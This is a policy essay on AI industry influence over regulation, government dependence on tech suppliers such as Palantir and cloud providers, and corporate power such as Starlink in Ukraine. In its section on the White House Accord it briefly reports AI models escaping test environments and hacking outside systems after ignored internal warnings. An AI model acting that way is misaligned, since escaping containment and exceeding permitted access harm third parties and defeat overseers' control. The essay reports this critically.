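Meta had tried to win over the Parliament. Between the 2024 election and January 2026, it met members of three right-wing and far-right groups 38 times, compared with one meeting with a far-right member in the whole previous term.

The data bill is not yet law. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the governments' negotiating position on 21 October 2026, and the Parliament still has to agree on its own. Its members have proposed more than 1,000 amendments, according to *Ranking*, an analysis by the Austrian privacy group noyb.

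The governments want to keep the existing definition of personal data, as Lexie White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. They had opposed changing it since February, and Europe's data protection authorities supported them. If they prevail, one of the proposals that most closely matched the industry's requests in the January analysis will not become law. But the governments would still make it easier to train AI on personal data, subject to safeguards, and would stop requiring consent for cookies that measure a website's audience, as Google had asked. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, sums up their position as more AI training and less data protection.

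The causation test produces different results for the proposal and the law. The companies probably influenced the Commission's proposal, since they lobbied early and in detail, and a general wish for competitiveness does not easily explain the registration change. But an analysis from January 2026 could compare their demands only with the proposal, and lawmakers then removed part of what the Commission had offered.

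### The attempt to stop the states

The US Congress has passed hardly any rules for AI companies, but each of the 50 states can write its own. In March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House to protect AI developers from state laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. Overriding state laws with a national law is called federal preemption.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives approved a ten-year moratorium on most state AI regulation in a large tax and spending bill. The moratorium would have put almost nothing in place of the state laws. In the Senate, supporters tied it to federal money for broadband, then tried to shorten it to five years. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors objected. So did Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state had recently passed a law to stop AI from imitating musicians' voices. On 1 July, the Senate removed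 the moratorium by 99 votes to 1.

The vote was a clear defeat for the companies that wanted the moratorium, but the margin exaggerates the opposition, because even its main champion, Senator Ted Cruz, voted to remove it once the compromise had collapsed. The industry was also divided. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had publicly called a ten-year moratorium "too blunt". Later that year, Republican leaders tried to put preemption into the annual defence bill and failed again.

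In an executive order of 11 December 2025, Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered too burdensome, and threatened the states that had them with the loss of some broadband money. The order named Colorado's law against discrimination by AI systems, which the state had already postponed to June 2026. The order's proposals for a national law would leave some state rules in place, including those on child safety.

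Because a president can't repeal a state law by order, the companies got only a threat against the states instead of what Congress had refused them. The threat may have discouraged some states, which was also the aim of the White House's pressure on the Utah lawmaker Doug Fiefia. It is harder to say whether companies caused the order. David Sacks, the venture capitalist who advised Trump on AI, campaigned for it from inside the government. Since he belonged to both the industry and the government, it is difficult even to ask whether one persuaded the other in his case.

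Congress tried again in 2026, this time with drafts that would also place requirements on AI companies. In June, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft that would suspend state laws for three years. The suspension would apply to laws on developing AI, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026), so laws on how people use AI might remain in force. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would have to be audited twice a year. House Democrats, unions and consumer groups rejected the draft within hours. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

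In September, senators were negotiating a stronger bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, but would also override state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The companies would have to accept far more regulation in exchange for preemption than in 2025, when they would have got it with almost no conditions.

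More lawmakers were now willing to regulate AI, but McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, didn't expect quick action. Just before the midterms, the only AI measure Congress seemed likely to pass concerned electricity costs, and News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) called it relatively toothless. In early December 2026, Congress still hadn't overridden the states' AI laws.

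The preemption campaign therefore fails the causation test so far, because the outcome the companies wanted hasn't happened.

### What companies won in the states

The two states that matter most to AI companies passed laws on frontier models, the most capable ones. The final laws were more favorable to the companies than the drafts.

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. It would also have let the state sue them over serious harm. Most of the big companies opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed a milder successor, SB 53, which Anthropic supported. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and it protects employees who raise concerns. It doesn't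 require audits, and the fine for a violation is at most $1 million, a trivial amount for these companies.

New York's RAISE Act changed even later in the process. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing a catastrophe. It set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill about a week after Trump's executive order, but only after the legislature's leaders had agreed to remove the ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. Companies will have to report incidents within 72 hours, a stricter deadline than California's, and a new state office will oversee the companies.

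California also passed rules for companion chatbots. Operators must have a procedure for responding to users who talk about suicide, and must regularly remind children that they are talking to a machine. On the same day, Newsom vetoed a tougher bill that would have kept many such chatbots away from children, after technology groups had campaigned against it.

These cases pass the causation test more convincingly than anything in Brussels. The companies objected to specific provisions, and the governors removed those provisions after a legislature had voted for them. But there are other explanations. After his first veto, Newsom asked a panel of experts what to do, and it recommended an approach based on transparency. Hochul wanted New York's rules to resemble California's, which is a respectable reason, although it meant the companies' success in California helped them in New York.

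But the result looks like what Carpenter and Moss would call weak capture, if it is capture at all. Californians know more about how frontier developers handle risk than they would if the state had passed no law. The companies failed to stop either state from acting, and they still want Congress to override both.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, a year to the day after Newsom signed SB 53, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. That same day, Trump had ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the accord is voluntary and two pages long, and signatures fill one of the pages.

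Companies that train and deploy frontier models are supposed to set up four layers of control. The first is a set of internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and after release. These have to cover biological, chemical and cyber risks, and the companies should make sure their models don't break into other people's systems. Second, an internal team checks that the controls work. Third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them too. Fourth, an independent committee of the company's board receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

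No public body carries out any of these four checks. Mascellino mentions no penalty for a company that ignores the accord and no duty to publish what the auditors find. The agreement creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to work out common standards, and accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

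Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility" for safety. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, Mark Zuckerberg stressed that the public needs to be confident that the technology works as intended. There is a reasonable case for the accord. The companies promised outside audits, which California had given up on, and a promise can take effect immediately, while Congress had been arguing for more than a year. A company that publicly promises audits and then skips them may also have to explain itself to customers and courts.

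Amodei signed it but called it only "a start". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, interprets it as making self-regulation Washington's official response to a series of alarming safety failures. Several of the signatories had recently disclosed that their models had escaped test environments and entered other systems. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems. If that's right, the first two layers can fail in a familiar way, when staff find a problem and the people in charge ignore it. Much then depends on the auditor and the board committee, and on whether the company can choose auditors who won't challenge it.

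Trump already opposed new safety rules for AI, and he called the meeting, so the companies were not solely responsible for this arrangement. Nor does the accord strictly replace a public decision, because no federal law had given an agency the job of checking the safety of frontier models. With all six companies at the meeting, the president could have asked Congress for such a law, but he asked the companies for a promise instead. They can withdraw it without breaking any law, whereas most of them must report serious incidents to California unless Congress or a court removes that duty.

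## Government contracts and dependence on suppliers

A government that buys AI can write its conditions into a contract, which a court will enforce, unlike the promises in the White House Accord. But buying also ties the government to a supplier, and leaving that supplier may cost far more than officials expected.

### How a purchase becomes dependence

The NHS, Britain's public health service, first hired Palantir in March 2020, paying £1 for work on its Covid-19 data store. Palantir's software links separate databases so that staff can search and analyse them together. That December the NHS signed a two-year contract with the company worth about £23 million. It later paid another £11.5 million to extend the work because the purchase of a new platform was running late, as HSJ's *NHSE pays £11.5m to extend Palantir data contract* reported. In November 2023 a group of companies led by Palantir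 won the contract for the new platform, worth up to £330 million over seven years.

Lock-in, a customer's inability to change supplier at a tolerable cost, often starts with a very low price, which makes the first contract look harmless, so few people examine it. Staff then load their data, connect other systems and build reports, all to fit that one product. The people who understood the old system leave or forget how it worked. When the contract ends, a rival has to persuade the agency to pay for the switch as well as the new product, so some rivals don't bid.

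In March 2026, Britain's tax authority gave Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, a ten-year contract worth £472 million. AWS was the only bidder, according to Computer Weekly's *SIT Committee urges Palantir exit in push to end US cloud grip*. An agency with only one bid can't bargain much, but the single bid doesn't prove that the agency was locked in to AWS, since rivals may have stayed away for other reasons.

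In a hypothetical example, an agency pays its supplier £10 million a year, and a rival offers an equally good system for £8 million. Switching would save £2 million a year but have a one-off cost of £9 million: £3 million to move the data, £2 million to retrain staff and £4 million to run both systems during the changeover. Over a three-year contract the agency would save only £6 million, so it stays with its current supplier. It would need four and a half years to break even.

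The supplier can do the same sum. If switching costs C and the new contract lasts T years, the agency will stay until the yearly price exceeds

rival's price + C / T = 8 + 9 / 3 = £11 million

So the supplier can add another £1 million a year and keep the customer. Over three years it collects £9 million more than the rival would have charged, enough to cover the free first year. This is why a sensible company might sell something for £1. The cheap start isn't necessarily a swindle, because an agency that gets one free year and then pays £11 million a year for three years spends £33 million, compared with £32 million at the rival's price throughout.

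The next renewal is riskier for the agency. If its own specialists have left by then and the cost of switching has grown to £15 million, the most it could have to pay rises to £13 million a year, and no supplier offers a second free year. This increase illustrates Schaake's loop. Conversely, an agency that could leave for £3 million would never have to pay more than £9 million a year.

### Nearly free AI for American agencies

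In August 2025, the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the whole US government, arranged low introductory prices for AI tools. It announced that each agency could have ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 (GSA, 2025). Anthropic then offered Claude to all three branches of government for $1 (GSA, 2025), and Google offered its Gemini tools for $0.47 per agency (GSA, 2025).

By May 2026, agencies had placed more than 120 orders, which gave about 3.4 million people access to AI tools. GSA estimates that these agreements saved roughly $1.4 billion. That figure presumably compares the offered prices with normal prices, which many agencies would never have paid for so many people.

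Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in government procurement law at George Washington University, thinks the real costs come later. She told a webinar that she would weep if she had to delete her Claude account and the projects in it. In FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending*, she distinguished this reliance on a familiar tool from technical lock-in to a single product, which she thought the deals might not create. She advised agencies to secure good terms immediately because "the leverage agencies have today will not survive renewal."

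The first renewals have gone better than that. OpenAI's new agreement started on 1 October 2026 and lasts 27 months. Agencies pay for what they use, at half the normal price, with no minimum order. Anthropic followed with a 40% discount on usage and no minimum purchase (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). Google extended its deal in November after the $0.47 offer ran out (Will, 2026, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*).

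Prices rose, as expected. With three companies selling similar products and no minimum orders, an agency can move its spending from one to another without breaking a contract. Usage records would be needed to tell whether agencies do switch. If almost every agency in 2028 still uses the chatbot it started with, Tillipman will appear to have been right that agencies stay with a supplier out of habit, even though their contracts let them switch.

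The government also has its own platform, USAi, which gives staff several companies' models in one place, making it easier to compare and switch between them. USAi used to be free for agencies, but Will (2026) reported in September that GSA now charges for it, in *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says*.

### The NHS postpones its exit

The platform that Palantir runs for the NHS sits on top of hospitals' existing systems. A hospital can use it to see which patients are waiting for surgery and when an operating theatre is free (Powell, *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?*, House of Commons Library, 2026). By June 2026, 168 NHS trusts had signed up, according to a ministerial answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *NHS* (2026).

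The contract protects the NHS fairly well on paper. According to NHS England's *Contract explainer*, the NHS committed to only three years, starting in March 2024, with options to extend by two years and then twice by one. Palantir may not sell NHS data or train AI on it. Staff can export the data at any time, and the NHS can take control of the service in an extreme emergency. The NHS owns what it commissions, including the common data model, but Palantir keeps the rights to Foundry, the underlying product. Thirty-three MPs signed a motion, UK Parliament's *Palantir and the NHS (No. 2)* (2026), objecting that this leaves the NHS "without real ownership". Both descriptions are accurate, because the NHS could take its data and designs elsewhere but would probably have to rebuild much of what runs on Foundry.

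The government's first chance to leave Palantir's NHS contract was in March 2027. In June 2026 the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *MPs warn that Palantir’s increasing presence in the UK public sector* (2026) urged the government to take it, and called Palantir's role "an unacceptable point of weakness". Palantir's Louis Mosley had already warned that leaving would "harm patient care", according to Digital Health's *Government considers use of break clause in Palantir NHS contract* (2026). Mosley has an obvious interest in making that claim, but if he is right, the NHS is locked in to Palantir.

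On 16 November, the health minister James Frith told MPs that the government would extend Palantir's NHS contract by two years and then end it. He called the extension "a bridge, not the destination" and said the NHS should avoid depending on any single technology (Stan, *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now*, 2026). Novara Media, citing the Financial Times, reported that a review had found changing supplier within four months would be too disruptive (*UK Government to Extend Palantir’s NHS Contract by Two Years*, 2026).

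Hegarty (2026), in *Three questions for ministers to answer about Palantir’s NHS contract*, written for the campaign group Foxglove, replies that nobody had to change supplier in four months, because the contract obliges Palantir to help with a handover for up to 24 months after it ends. If so, the four-month deadline was a poor argument for the extension. The government's stronger reason was that it had no successor ready, although it had known the date since 2023.

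The new timetable may produce the same problem. Frith expects the tender to begin in the second half of 2027 and take 18 months, so the government would choose a winner between January and June 2029. But the extension ends in March 2029, according to *Palantir and the NHS*, an account of the dispute by the campaigning doctors' group EveryDoctor. A new supplier would have three months at most to take over, so the government will probably need either the handover clause or another extension. Frith hasn't said whether Palantir may bid for the new contract.

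Ministers still made this decision, so there was no displacement. But three years of using Palantir's product had made one of their options much less attractive. It won't be clear whether they can reverse the arrangement until they try.

### The cloud underneath

Palantir's contract is small compared with what the state spends on cloud computing, which means renting computers and software over the internet. In *Forget Palantir, Microsoft is the government’s real tech problem*, McCluggage, a former director of IT strategy in the British government, argues that the government depends more on Microsoft because its software is on every civil servant's desk.

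British customers' cloud spending came to £10.5 billion in 2024, and AWS and Microsoft each receive between 30% and 40% of such spending, according to Data Centre Review's *AWS, Microsoft to face competition probe* (2025). MPs on the science committee put the government's cloud spending at about £10 billion a year. Their figure probably includes much more than cloud infrastructure, because otherwise the government would be almost the only customer.

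An internal Cabinet Office paper, reported by IT Brew (2024), warned that lock-in could make it harder to negotiate fair prices. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) then investigated the whole cloud market. According to its *Actions on cloud and business software*, the CMA found that Amazon and Microsoft have significant market power. It also identified three obstacles to leaving them: "egress fees" for moving data out, poor compatibility with rivals' systems, and Microsoft licences that made it harder to run its software on other companies' clouds.

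The CMA's *Cloud services market investigation*, which ended in July 2025, recommended considering Microsoft and AWS for "strategic market status", which allows the CMA to impose rules on how a company behaves. For cloud services, the CMA accepted voluntary commitments instead, which Tech Policy Press notes was a departure from its own investigators' recommendation. Microsoft had already stopped charging customers who moved to another cloud, and it now extended this to transfers over its own network from British data centres. The Stack reports that AWS made transfers free for British customers who switch individual services as well as for those who leave entirely.

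These concessions help, but free transfer reduces only part of the cost of switching. In the invented example, it would lower the £3 million for moving data but leave the £6 million for retraining and running two systems unchanged. In October 2026 the CMA said that both companies could do more, according to Reuters' *AWS, Microsoft can do more to address cloud services barriers* (2026). It also proposed strategic market status for Microsoft's business software in its *Proposed decision* (2026).

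### Europe's dependence on three companies

Amazon, Microsoft and Google are often called hyperscalers because they run cloud computing at the largest scale. In *How Europe Can Escape a Captured AI Ecosystem*, part of a series with the AI Now Institute, Kaltheuner and Saari (2026) argue that even successful European AI companies depend on the hyperscalers. European start-ups rent their computers from the hyperscalers and often compete with them, and much of what the start-ups earn goes to the hyperscalers or to American AI companies. Nvidia bought Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and the German translation company DeepL became a partner of AWS.

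Kaltheuner and Saari don't expect better or cheaper models to end governments' dependence on suppliers. If many companies offer similarly good models, the profits may go to whoever owns the chips and data centres. Or AI companies may sell agents that become so embedded in an organisation's work that they are too expensive to remove. Kaltheuner and Saari think large buyers can influence the result by demanding systems they can move elsewhere.

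In Green European Journal's *Freeing Europe from Cloud Giants* (2026), an interview about her book *The Rulers*, the economist Cecilia Rikap compares the cloud to a supermarket for digital technology. Customers can rent thousands of products, including other companies' software and models, but never receive the code. In her terms, a company has a "chokepoint" if it controls one market, as Nvidia does with chip design, and a "panopticon" if it sees and organises activity across many markets. She thinks only Amazon, Microsoft and Google combine several chokepoints with the widest panopticon, so she doesn't count Nvidia among the rulers, although it is worth more than any of them.

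Her analysis explains why switching chatbots may not make a government much more independent. For example, OpenAI's agreement with GSA lets agencies order through cloud marketplaces, so an agency could replace one model with another and keep paying the same cloud company. She also says the three companies produce around 90% of their research jointly with other organisations, but this is weaker evidence because joint papers are normal in science and don't show who chose the research questions.

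Discussions of European dependence also tend to mix concerns about the American government's power with concerns about suppliers' power. British MPs worry that American authorities could demand data under a US law, the Cloud Act. Buying from a British company would reduce that power, but a British company can lock in a hospital just as firmly as an American one can.

### Public bodies that changed supplier

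Munich is often cited as a warning against switching suppliers. The city decided in 2003 to replace Windows with Linux, a free operating system, and by 2013 nearly 15,000 of its computers ran the city's own version. Staff complained about faults and about documents that didn't open properly, a new mayor was unenthusiastic, and in 2017 the council voted to return to Windows, at an estimated cost of about €50 million. Consultants hired by the city had found that its IT organisation caused more trouble than Linux did. The case is therefore poor evidence that switching is technically impossible, but it shows that a city can pay to switch and later have to pay to switch back.

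The German state of Schleswig-Holstein has done better so far. It is moving about 30,000 employees from Microsoft's office programs to LibreOffice, a free alternative, and in 2025 it moved more than 40,000 mailboxes away from Microsoft. Courts and other offices complained of delays and faults during the move. The state's digital ministry expected to save over €15 million in licence fees in 2026 and to spend a one-time €9 million on the switch. On those figures, the savings would cover the expense in about seven months.

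The ministry is evaluating its own project, and its figures leave out the hours employees lost. At the end of 2025, about a fifth of the workplaces outside the tax administration still needed Microsoft's programs because specialised software relied on Word or Excel. Still, the case is evidence against any simple claim that governments can't leave their suppliers. Word processors are easier to replace than a hospital data platform. The state also worked on the switch for years, which may have mattered more than the choice of software.

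### Who answers for a contractor

Contracts can also make it hard to find out who did what. In the United States, police who hire a hacking company, as in Schaake's example, should still be bound by the legal limits on searches, because courts treat a private person who carries out a search on behalf of the police as an agent of the government. Agencies can avoid those limits more easily by buying information. American agencies have bought location data from commercial brokers, though they would normally need a warrant to demand such data from a phone company.

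Even a lawful government contract can be hard to examine. In 2016 the FBI paid an outside company to unlock the iPhone of a man who had carried out a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. News organisations asked who the company was and what it had charged. A federal judge let the FBI keep both secret, partly because the company might be less able than the FBI to protect itself from hackers.

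When WhatsApp sued NSO, the maker of the Pegasus spyware, for hacking about 1,400 of its users, NSO argued that it deserved the immunity of the foreign governments it worked for. American courts rejected that argument. In 2025 a jury ordered NSO to pay about $168 million, which the judge later cut to about $4 million while forbidding NSO to target WhatsApp again. WhatsApp's owner, Meta, had the money for a six-year lawsuit that few of the victims could have afforded.

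Schaake blames commercial secrecy for some failed records requests. In 2019, the US Supreme Court made such secrecy easier to claim when it ruled in a case about stores' food-stamp sales. A company no longer has to show that disclosure would seriously harm it. An agency can usually withhold commercial information that the company keeps private and shared on the understanding that it would stay private.

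When a supplier keeps its formula secret, a court can sometimes protect the people affected by restricting how the public body uses it. Houston's school district rated teachers with a formula owned by the software company SAS and could dismiss those who scored badly. The teachers sued because they couldn't check their scores. In 2017 a federal judge let their case go ahead and suggested that the proper remedy was for the district to stop using a secret formula for such decisions, which would leave the company's trade secret intact. The district then settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they couldn't verify.

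### Maven and the war in Iran

The Pentagon is one of Palantir's most important customers. In 2025 the US Army combined 75 contracts into one agreement with the company, under which it can spend up to $10 billion over ten years but is free to spend much less. In the same year the Pentagon raised the spending limit for Maven, Palantir's system for finding and selecting military targets, to about $1.3 billion. It also signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic, and later fell out with Anthropic over how the military could use the company's models.

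The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, and that one strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

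Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). Maven reportedly used Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, told an interviewer in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, 2026).

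These statements could all be true. If the software displayed an old entry for the building, it may have worked as designed, and an officer may still have approved the strike because the system's list looked reliable. To find out, investigators would need to know who entered the data, when anyone last checked it, what Maven showed and how long the officer had to decide. The companies may hold some of this information, but the government is mainly responsible for the public not knowing it, because the Pentagon decides whether to publish it.

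### The public accountability extension

Schaake proposes holding contractors to the government's own duties, an idea she calls the "public accountability extension". In her interview with Stanford HAI, she applied it to discrimination as well as to hacking and records. American state and local governments are not allowed to discriminate between citizens on sensitive grounds, but in her view the technology they buy often does, and no one is held accountable.

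The proposal is workable, at least for documents, because parts of it already exist. Florida requires contractors acting on behalf of a public agency to keep public records and release them. British ministers can bring contractors under the Freedom of Information Act but have rarely used that power, and in 2019 the Information Commissioner asked Parliament to extend the law further.

Deciding where the duty should stop is harder. A hospital may hire a data company that rents computers from a cloud provider such as Amazon and uses another company's model. If the duty covers only the data company, the important records may be with one of the others. If it covers all of them, Amazon may have to answer requests about hospitals whose data it can't read. Complying would also be harder for a small company than for Microsoft, so the duty could reduce the number of bidders.

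Holding contractors to the government's standard of accountability achieves little where the government can keep its own secrets. In the case of Maven, Palantir would get the same national security exemptions as the Pentagon. An agency could also blame a contractor for a decision the agency should have checked, so the agency would have to stay fully liable too. The Houston case suggests that agency liability alone can achieve a good deal, because an agency that loses in court has a reason to demand better terms from its supplier.

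### The state as customer

Governments have always bought things from specialists, as Schaake accepts, and air forces are not expected to build their own jets. A defender of outsourcing can add that the state writes the contract, as the NHS did when it banned Palantir from training AI on patients' data. GSA has also drafted standard terms for AI contracts. Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that GSA revised the terms after the industry complained, but that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia still objected to parts of the new version. Their objections suggest that suppliers did not dictate the terms.

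This is a good answer to the claim that every contract hands over public power, but terms are only useful if the customer can tell when the supplier breaks them and is able to act. The F-35 fighter jet is a good example of the problem. The Pentagon didn't secure all the technical data it needs to maintain the jet, and government auditors have criticised its dependence on the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, for years. Hardly anyone would call that dependence a coup, but it is expensive, and it shows that lock-in is much older than AI.

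An agency has to spend money every year to stay able to change suppliers, and it may seem to get nothing in return. It has to employ people who understand the system, keep its data in a form that others can use and perhaps give a second supplier some of the work. Suppose that in the invented example this costs £1 million a year and keeps the cost of switching at £3 million instead of letting it rise to £15 million. The supplier can then charge at most £9 million a year, compared with £13 million. After that £1 million is paid, the agency saves up to £3 million a year, even if it never changes supplier.

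## Company decisions that bind the public

A government that can't leave its supplier may pay too much, and it must also accept the supplier's decisions about who may use the product and for what. Those decisions can affect soldiers, judges or patients who have no contract with the company. Some scholars think the largest technology companies make so many such decisions that we should treat the companies as sovereigns.

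### The argument that companies are sovereign

Ian Bremmer made the best-known version of this argument in "The Technopolar Moment", a 2021 article in Foreign Affairs. In his own summary of the article, *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?*, he wrote that a handful of companies now compete with states for influence. His main evidence was what they did after rioters stormed the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Without any government telling them to, Facebook and Twitter banned Donald Trump, who was still president; PayPal, Stripe and Shopify cut him off; and Amazon, Apple and Google dropped Parler, a social network that the rioters had used.

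Bremmer acknowledges that powerful companies aren't new. He thinks companies like the East India Company were different because they worked in physical space and through governments, whereas technology companies created the digital world and write its rules. As more of life moves there, their power grows. But the East India Company is an awkward example for him, because it had its own army and ruled much of India, which no technology company has come close to doing, and the British Parliament still took India away from it in 1858.

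The security company FireEye was the first to discover the Russian hackers who had broken into American government agencies in 2020. He credited Microsoft in another of his examples, but both are private-sector companies, so his point still holds.

The legal scholar Frank Pasquale had made a narrower argument in 2017, in LPE Project's *From Territorial to Functional Sovereignty*. He uses "functional sovereignty" to describe a company's power to govern one activity, such as renting out rooms or selling goods online, wherever it takes place, whereas a state governs a territory. He was most concerned about companies that settle disputes between other people, as Amazon does when a buyer and a seller disagree about a refund.

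Amazon could take over this job because the courts are hard for customers to use. American law lets companies push customers into private arbitration and has made it harder for them to sue as a group, and small claims courts are overwhelmed. A buyer with a broken toaster therefore does better to complain to Amazon. The more buyers and sellers rely on Amazon to settle their disputes, the more they need to stay on good terms with it, and the less they depend on the courts. This resembles Schaake's loop, with judges in place of government engineers.

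Pasquale also described how American cities competed for Amazon's second headquarters. Chicago offered to let the company keep $1.32 billion of its workers' income taxes, and Stonecrest, a town in Georgia, offered 345 acres for a new town called Amazon, with Jeff Bezos as its possible mayor. This looks more like structural power than sovereignty, because the cities volunteered. Amazon accepted neither offer and chose sites in New York and Virginia in 2018, but it dropped the New York site three months later because of local opposition.

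### What states can still do

The Harvard political scientist Stephen Walt replied to Bremmer in Foreign Policy within weeks. In the passage quoted in Boston Global Forum's *Big Tech Won’t Remake the Global Order* (2021), he points out that companies owe their privileges to governments, including legal personhood, limited liability and Section 230, the American law that protects platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post. States also control the legitimate use of force, and in an emergency people turn to the government rather than to the head of Apple. The Chinese company Huawei suddenly couldn't buy the chips it needed because a government had decided to block the sales.

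Governments can also break up companies, which have no such power over countries. The United States broke up Standard Oil in 1911 and AT&T in 1984.

Bremmer concedes much of this. He calls corporations "state creations" and notes that their servers, staff and money are all in some state's territory. The Week quotes him as saying they "face constraints on their power to act". But he doubts that governments are always able and willing to use their powers. Bradford explains that governments may hesitate because economic growth and national security increasingly depend on what these companies build.

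A government can take years to break up a company, while a company can cut off a customer in minutes. The US government sued AT&T in 1974, and the breakup took ten years. Walt's argument is a good answer to the claim that companies will replace states, but it doesn't settle who makes a particular decision at a given moment.

In *“Technopolarity” Is Not a Thing* (2022), Daniel Drezner, a political scientist at Tufts University, called the idea of treating technology companies as states "bonkers". He drew on that year's news. The Chinese government was more willing to let TikTok die than to let an American company have its algorithm. Washington restricted chip exports even though this hurt Apple and Intel. Elon Musk needed Saudi money to buy Twitter, and he had no reply when a European commissioner told him that it would have to follow European rules. Drezner argued that capital depends on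 the state at least as much as Marxists say the state depends on capital.

Some of his evidence has not held up. He took Meta's falling share price and Musk's troubles at Twitter as signs that Zuckerberg and Musk were losing power, but Meta recovered and Musk was working inside the US government little more than two years later. His evidence about states has held up better. Brazil, for example, banned X, formerly Twitter, nationwide for several weeks in 2024.

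In *Tech Firms Are Not Sovereigns*, a 2018 essay for the Hoover Institution, law professor Andrew Keane Woods recalls that people predicted the end of state power over the internet as early as 1996, and that it didn't happen. He asks which states can pursue their aims against global technology companies, and how, rather than whether states can do so at all. That question is more useful because a company may have to obey Washington while a smaller country has little power over it.

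### Starlink in Ukraine

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, began sending Starlink terminals to Ukraine within days of Russia's invasion in February 2022, and the Ukrainian army soon relied on them. According to SBS's *'Ignorance and a big ego'* (2023), private donations and a contract with a US foreign aid agency paid for the service at first. The Pentagon announced its own contract with Starlink only in June 2023. Musk therefore made his most controversial early decisions before the Pentagon had such a contract with him.

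The most famous story about Musk's Starlink decisions is wrong, and it comes from an extract from Walter Isaacson's biography of him, which The Washington Post published in September 2023. The extract said Musk had told engineers to turn off coverage near Crimea while Ukrainian sea drones were on their way to attack the Russian fleet. Isaacson soon withdrew this. In posts quoted by KTVZ, he explained that the Ukrainians mistakenly thought there was coverage as far as Crimea and asked Musk to turn it on, and that Musk refused because of an earlier policy they hadn't known about. Jalopnik's *Musk Turned Off Starlink In Crimea Before Ukraine Attack On Russia* reports that the Post added a correction saying Musk had disabled coverage within 100 km of the Crimean coast before the attack began.

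So Musk declined to help with an attack rather than interrupting one. Fortune (2023) quotes him as saying that SpaceX would otherwise have been "explicitly complicit in a major act of war". The drones failed either way, but we normally give people more freedom to refuse help than to withdraw it halfway.

Musk may not have been free to agree. He told a conference that September that American sanctions covered Crimea, that SpaceX needed the government's approval to provide service there, and that he would have obeyed an order from the president. But Bremmer writes in GZERO Media's article that even the Pentagon couldn't change Musk's mind, and he cites the episode as an example of technopolar power. If Musk's account is right, the US government could have made this decision, but apparently nobody got it to do so in time.

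In a later and more serious report, Reuters wrote in July 2025 that Musk had ordered an actual Starlink shutdown during Ukraine's counteroffensive in September 2022. Three people familiar with the order said he told a senior engineer in California to cut coverage in areas including Kherson, according to Deccan Herald's *Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service as Ukraine retook territory* (2025), which carried the story. The Kyiv Independent's *Musk ordered Starlink shutdown during Ukraine's 2022 Kherson counteroffensive, Reuters reports* adds that Ukrainian troops were trying to encircle Russian forces near the town of Beryslav at the time. RBC-Ukraine reports that SpaceX staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals.

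SpaceX called the report inaccurate, and the three people are anonymous. If they are right, Musk cut off a working service to an army fighting in its own country. Ukraine recaptured the area that November, so the shutdown delayed it by at most two months, though soldiers may have died because of the delay.

SpaceX has also used the same control at Ukraine's request. By early 2026, Russian forces had obtained thousands of terminals and were fitting them to drones. A general blackout would have cut off Ukraine's own troops, so Ukraine worked with SpaceX on a "white list" of Ukrainian terminals that would let the company disconnect only the Russian ones, The Washington Times (2026) reported. SpaceX blocked the Russian users on 1 February, and the Institute for the Study of War judged that the block was already making it harder for Russia to hit Ukrainian supply lines.

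### Ten days in October 2026

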